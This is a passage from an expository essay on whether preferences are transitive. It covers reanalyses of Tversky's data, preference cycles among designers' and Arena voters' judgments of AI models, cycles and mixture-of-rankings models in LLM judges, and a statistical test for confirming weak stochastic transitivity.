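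Tversky recognised that people often choose differently when they see the same pair again, so he tested for weak stochastic transitivity. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data and data from more than twenty other studies of humans and animals. They object that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having a cyclic preference. If her ranking varies from one moment to the next, her choice rates can form a Condorcet cycle, with moments in place of voters. Tversky's data pass the triangle test, so a mixture of rankings can explain them. The psychologists conclude that there is no unambiguous evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences, and that any claim that they do requires evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt".

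A mixture of rankings is a real possibility, because preferences can be unstable without being cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes an experiment in which people with damage to part of the frontal lobe chose between five items in each category, fifteen times for each pair. The researchers applied the triangle test to each person's choices. As the title indicates, the patients' preferences were unstable but transitive.

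In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's experiment and fitted a model in which people compare two gambles one dimension at a time. The model predicts either transitive choices or a cycle, depending on how much weight a person gives to differences on each dimension. It fits most of the individual data very well, and many people violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicts. This is a reason to take the cycles seriously, because a mixture of rankings could produce many other patterns equally well. But a good fit doesn't rule out a mixture, and the objection to weak stochastic transitivity as a test still applies.

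Researchers also disagree about which people to count as intransitive. Kalenscher and colleagues used a numerical index to identify such people in a brain-imaging study. In their commentary *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argued that the index did not follow from any quantitative model of choice, and they reclassified the participants by weak stochastic transitivity and by the mixture of rankings. Economists have since used response times to infer preferences in the same data without assuming a particular model of mistakes, and they conclude that some of the cycles are real.

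Regenwetter and colleagues start by assuming transitivity and ask whether the data are strong enough to reject it. The triangle test rarely rejects it, since a population in which a third of the people always made cyclic judgments would pass. Their reanalysis therefore undermines the usual evidence for cyclic preferences without showing that people's preferences are transitive. Even if some people's choices are cyclic, Tversky's gambles suggest that the cycles come from a shortcut like the one Voorhoeve describes, which makes them poor support for a claim about what is really better.

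### Human judgments of AI output

Cycle rates from different datasets are hard to compare, because larger sets of options have more chances to contain a cycle. Ten options contain 120 groups of three. If each group had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, 70% of such sets would contain at least one. Each rate therefore needs a baseline for the same number of options and raters.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers, in two panels of five, to judge images from four AI models. The designers compared all six pairs of images for each prompt. There were nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, and a separate set of 80 prompts for each criterion. If the designers had ranked the images at random, the majority preferences would have contained a cycle for 21.1% of prompts. The observed rates were lower on every criterion, ranging from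 6.2% for whether the requested text appeared correctly to 15.0% for three others, including both measures of overall preference.

On five of the nine criteria, the difference from random raters is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger when all nine are combined, since there were cycles for 84 of 720 prompts and random raters would have produced about 152. The designers therefore shared some sense of which images were better, but it was weak.

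The low rates of cycles don't rule out factions among the designers, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that they do. If three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite ranking, the majority always agrees with the three, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Disagreement makes cycles common only when the designers are split in something like Condorcet's three-way pattern.

No individual designer's judgments contained a cycle. Each designer in a panel judged 80 prompts on every criterion, which gives 3,600 sets of four images and 14,400 groups of three. At the 16% rate implied by the memory study, mistakes would have produced about 2,300 cycles. Designers probably make fewer mistakes when the same four images keep returning, and they kept choosing "until their ranking was settled", so the procedure may have encouraged consistency. In any case, the cycles in the majorities came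 from disagreement between designers whose own rankings were consistent.

The same is true of two datasets that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison, the Sushi rankings and rankings of films that they derived from each person's ratings in MovieLens. In random panels of five people and four items, the majorities formed a cycle 10.7% of the time for sushi and 14.6% for films. These rates are close to those for graphic design, even though no one person's preferences could form a cycle.

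Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, looked for cycles among AI models, pooling votes over many prompts for each comparison. They examined seven datasets of human votes, including five from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) that covered text, images, vision and search. Four of the seven violated weak stochastic transitivity, but all seven had a Condorcet winner. For questions about images, for example, voters preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gemini 2.0 Flash. But they preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to all three, so the cycle did not interfere with choosing the best model.

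Some of these cycles may be noise. In one dataset of image generators, the majorities around a cycle were 52%, 52% and 51%. Distinguishing 51% from an even split at the usual 5% significance level takes about 9,600 votes on a pair, and Gharat and colleagues don't test whether the cycles are statistically significant. In three of the datasets, they kept any set of models in which each pair had at least one vote, so some of the rates may be based on very few votes. Even if the cycle is real, its rates sum to only 155%, so voters who each had a consistent ranking could easily have produced it.

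The Condorcet winners are harder to attribute to chance. If every majority were a coin toss, a set of eight models, like the image generators, would have a Condorcet winner only 6% of the time. But this result is about average performance across prompts, so a model can be the Condorcet winner overall while the answers to a particular prompt form a top cycle.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and these models' judgments also form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports cycles among answers to the same question at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The dataset consists of human preferences, but these rates are for AI judges only. If the researchers excluded the groups they call untestable from the total, the rates are higher than they would be for all groups of three answers.

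Random variation is unlikely to explain these cycles, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer, asked each question three times, and took the majority. A systematic bias can still produce a cycle, for example if a judge favours whichever answer comes first and the order differs between pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for both Gemini and Llama and barely changed for GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles. All three models agreed with human preferences on 68% to 69% of comparisons, so they were almost equally accurate despite large differences in consistency.

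Irrelevant features of an answer can have a similar effect. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and rewrote the one an AI judge had rejected, making it more assertive, longer or more flattering. The judges changed their preference about 35% of the time when they compared the answers directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately. If a feature like tone decides close comparisons but not others, an AI judge can produce a cycle in the same way Tversky's students did.

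Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a single language model can behave like a group of raters. They asked seven models to compare jokes by funniness, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life, and to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

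For each group of three, the researchers measured how far the rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with simulations in which one item's chance of beating another depended only on the difference between their average win rates. In nearly every case the real shortfall was larger than the simulations could explain. It remained larger when they analysed each wording and order separately, so wording and order can't fully explain it. The excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 on the Moral Machine.

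Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single noisy ranking can explain these choices, but their test supports a narrower conclusion. It uses average win rates in place of scores, which is a good approximation only when the scores are close together. It also assumes that noise affects every item in the same way. Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z, but its comparisons involving x are noisier. It might choose x over y 60% of the time, y over z 95% of the time and x over z 60% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though they come from a single ranking and the majority choices follow it.

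To test their own explanation, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. The chance of choosing i over j is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}} \right].$$

In each comparison, the model uses ranking k with probability π_k. It then chooses between the two options by coin toss with probability α_k, and otherwise follows a Bradley–Terry model with scores θ. The researchers fitted the mixture to four-fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases it predicted the choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine.

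The mixture doesn't explain all the violations. OLMo 3's choices between half-lives showed one of the largest excesses, nearly 8 percentage points, but the best mixture put all the weight on a single ranking. It also did so for Gemma 4 on the Moral Machine, where the excess was about 3 points. In both cases the violations must come from something other than switching between rankings, such as noise that differs from pair to pair.

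The factual tasks are a useful check because cities have a correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the one it used most. Groups that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% on average. This is confusion about a fact, so a similar pattern in a moral task may also be confusion and doesn't by itself show that the model holds several coherent sets of values.

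The researchers also fitted the mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine and found three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common one protected children and pregnant women, and the next protected high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third had no such clear pattern. This looks like ordinary moral disagreement, most of which would be hidden if only the majority preference were reported. But the researchers didn't test the votes for transitivity, so we can't infer from this result how often human judgments form cycles. The mixture couldn't have revealed individual cycles either, because every ranking in it is transitive and its predictions therefore always pass the triangle test.

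### Confirming transitivity

Most of these tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. When the data are scarce, they don't reject it, which is easy to mistake for evidence that preferences are transitive. The test in Toyoda (2026), *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails, and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

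For three options, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the observed rates around the circle, meaning x over y, y over z, and z over x. Apart from the case where all are exactly 50%, weak stochastic transitivity fails when all three are at least 50% or all three are at most 50%. The test measures how strongly the data oppose the nearest such case. With n comparisons of each pair, the evidence that a rate r differs from 50% is

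$$D(r) = 2n\,\big[\,r\ln 2r + (1-r)\ln 2(1-r)\,\big].$$

We add up D separately for the rates below 50% and the rates above 50%, and take the smaller sum. If that sum is greater than 4.23, we can conclude at the 5% level that weak stochastic transitivity holds. With more than three options, we use the smallest result from any group of three. Toyoda proves that the same cut-off works for any number of options when n is large.

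Suppose 60% of raters prefer x to y, 60% prefer y to z, and 70% prefer x to z. The rates around the cycle are then 60% for x over y, 60% for y over z, and 30% for z over x. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the rate below 50% gives 16.5 and the two above 50% give a total of 8.1. The result is the smaller number, 8.1, which is high enough for the test to confirm transitivity. With 50 comparisons of each pair, the result is only 4.0 and the test is inconclusive. In the running example, all the rates are above 50%, so the sum for rates below 50% is zero and the test can't confirm transitivity, however many raters take part.

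Confirmation takes many comparisons when the votes are nearly tied. If the majorities for x over y and y over z are only 51%, the test needs about 5,300 comparisons of each pair. It also requires the same number of independent comparisons for every pair, which Arena's votes don't provide. Toyoda has tried the test only on simulated data.

A positive result would still be useful to developers. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, it would mean that a scalar reward model can match the majority on every pair, ties aside. It would not show whether individual raters are consistent, since a fifth of them may make cyclic judgments even when the majorities are consistent.

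### Judgments about populations

None of these measurements concerns populations. The Moral Machine is about who should live, but Chawla and colleagues used only dilemmas with one person on each side, so no one had to weigh small benefits to many people against large benefits to a few. Temkin's polls about pain come closer, but he asked only about a pair of similar pains and a pair of extremes, not about every step between the extremes. People who chose as he expected both times might still reject one of those steps if asked about it.

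A direct experiment would ask people to compare Small with Mixed, Mixed with Large, and Large with Small. Even many cycles in the direction that Temkin's argument predicts would be weak evidence that people's rankings are intransitive, because a single mistake can produce that cycle. Someone who ranks populations by total welfare only has to make a mistake between Small and Large, someone who ranks by average welfare between Small and Mixed, and someone who limits aggregation between Mixed and Large. The opposite cycle would take each of them two mistakes. If each answer has an 80% chance of matching the person's ranking, about 13% of people would produce the predicted cycle by accident and only 3% the opposite one, even though everyone's ranking is transitive.

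The experimenter would therefore have to ask the same people again, after enough time for them to forget their answers. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than 2% would produce the same cycle twice. If 10% did, independent mistakes could not explain it. A shortcut could still explain it, because someone who ignores small differences will ignore them again. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to show each person her three verdicts side by side and ask whether she wanted to change any of them.
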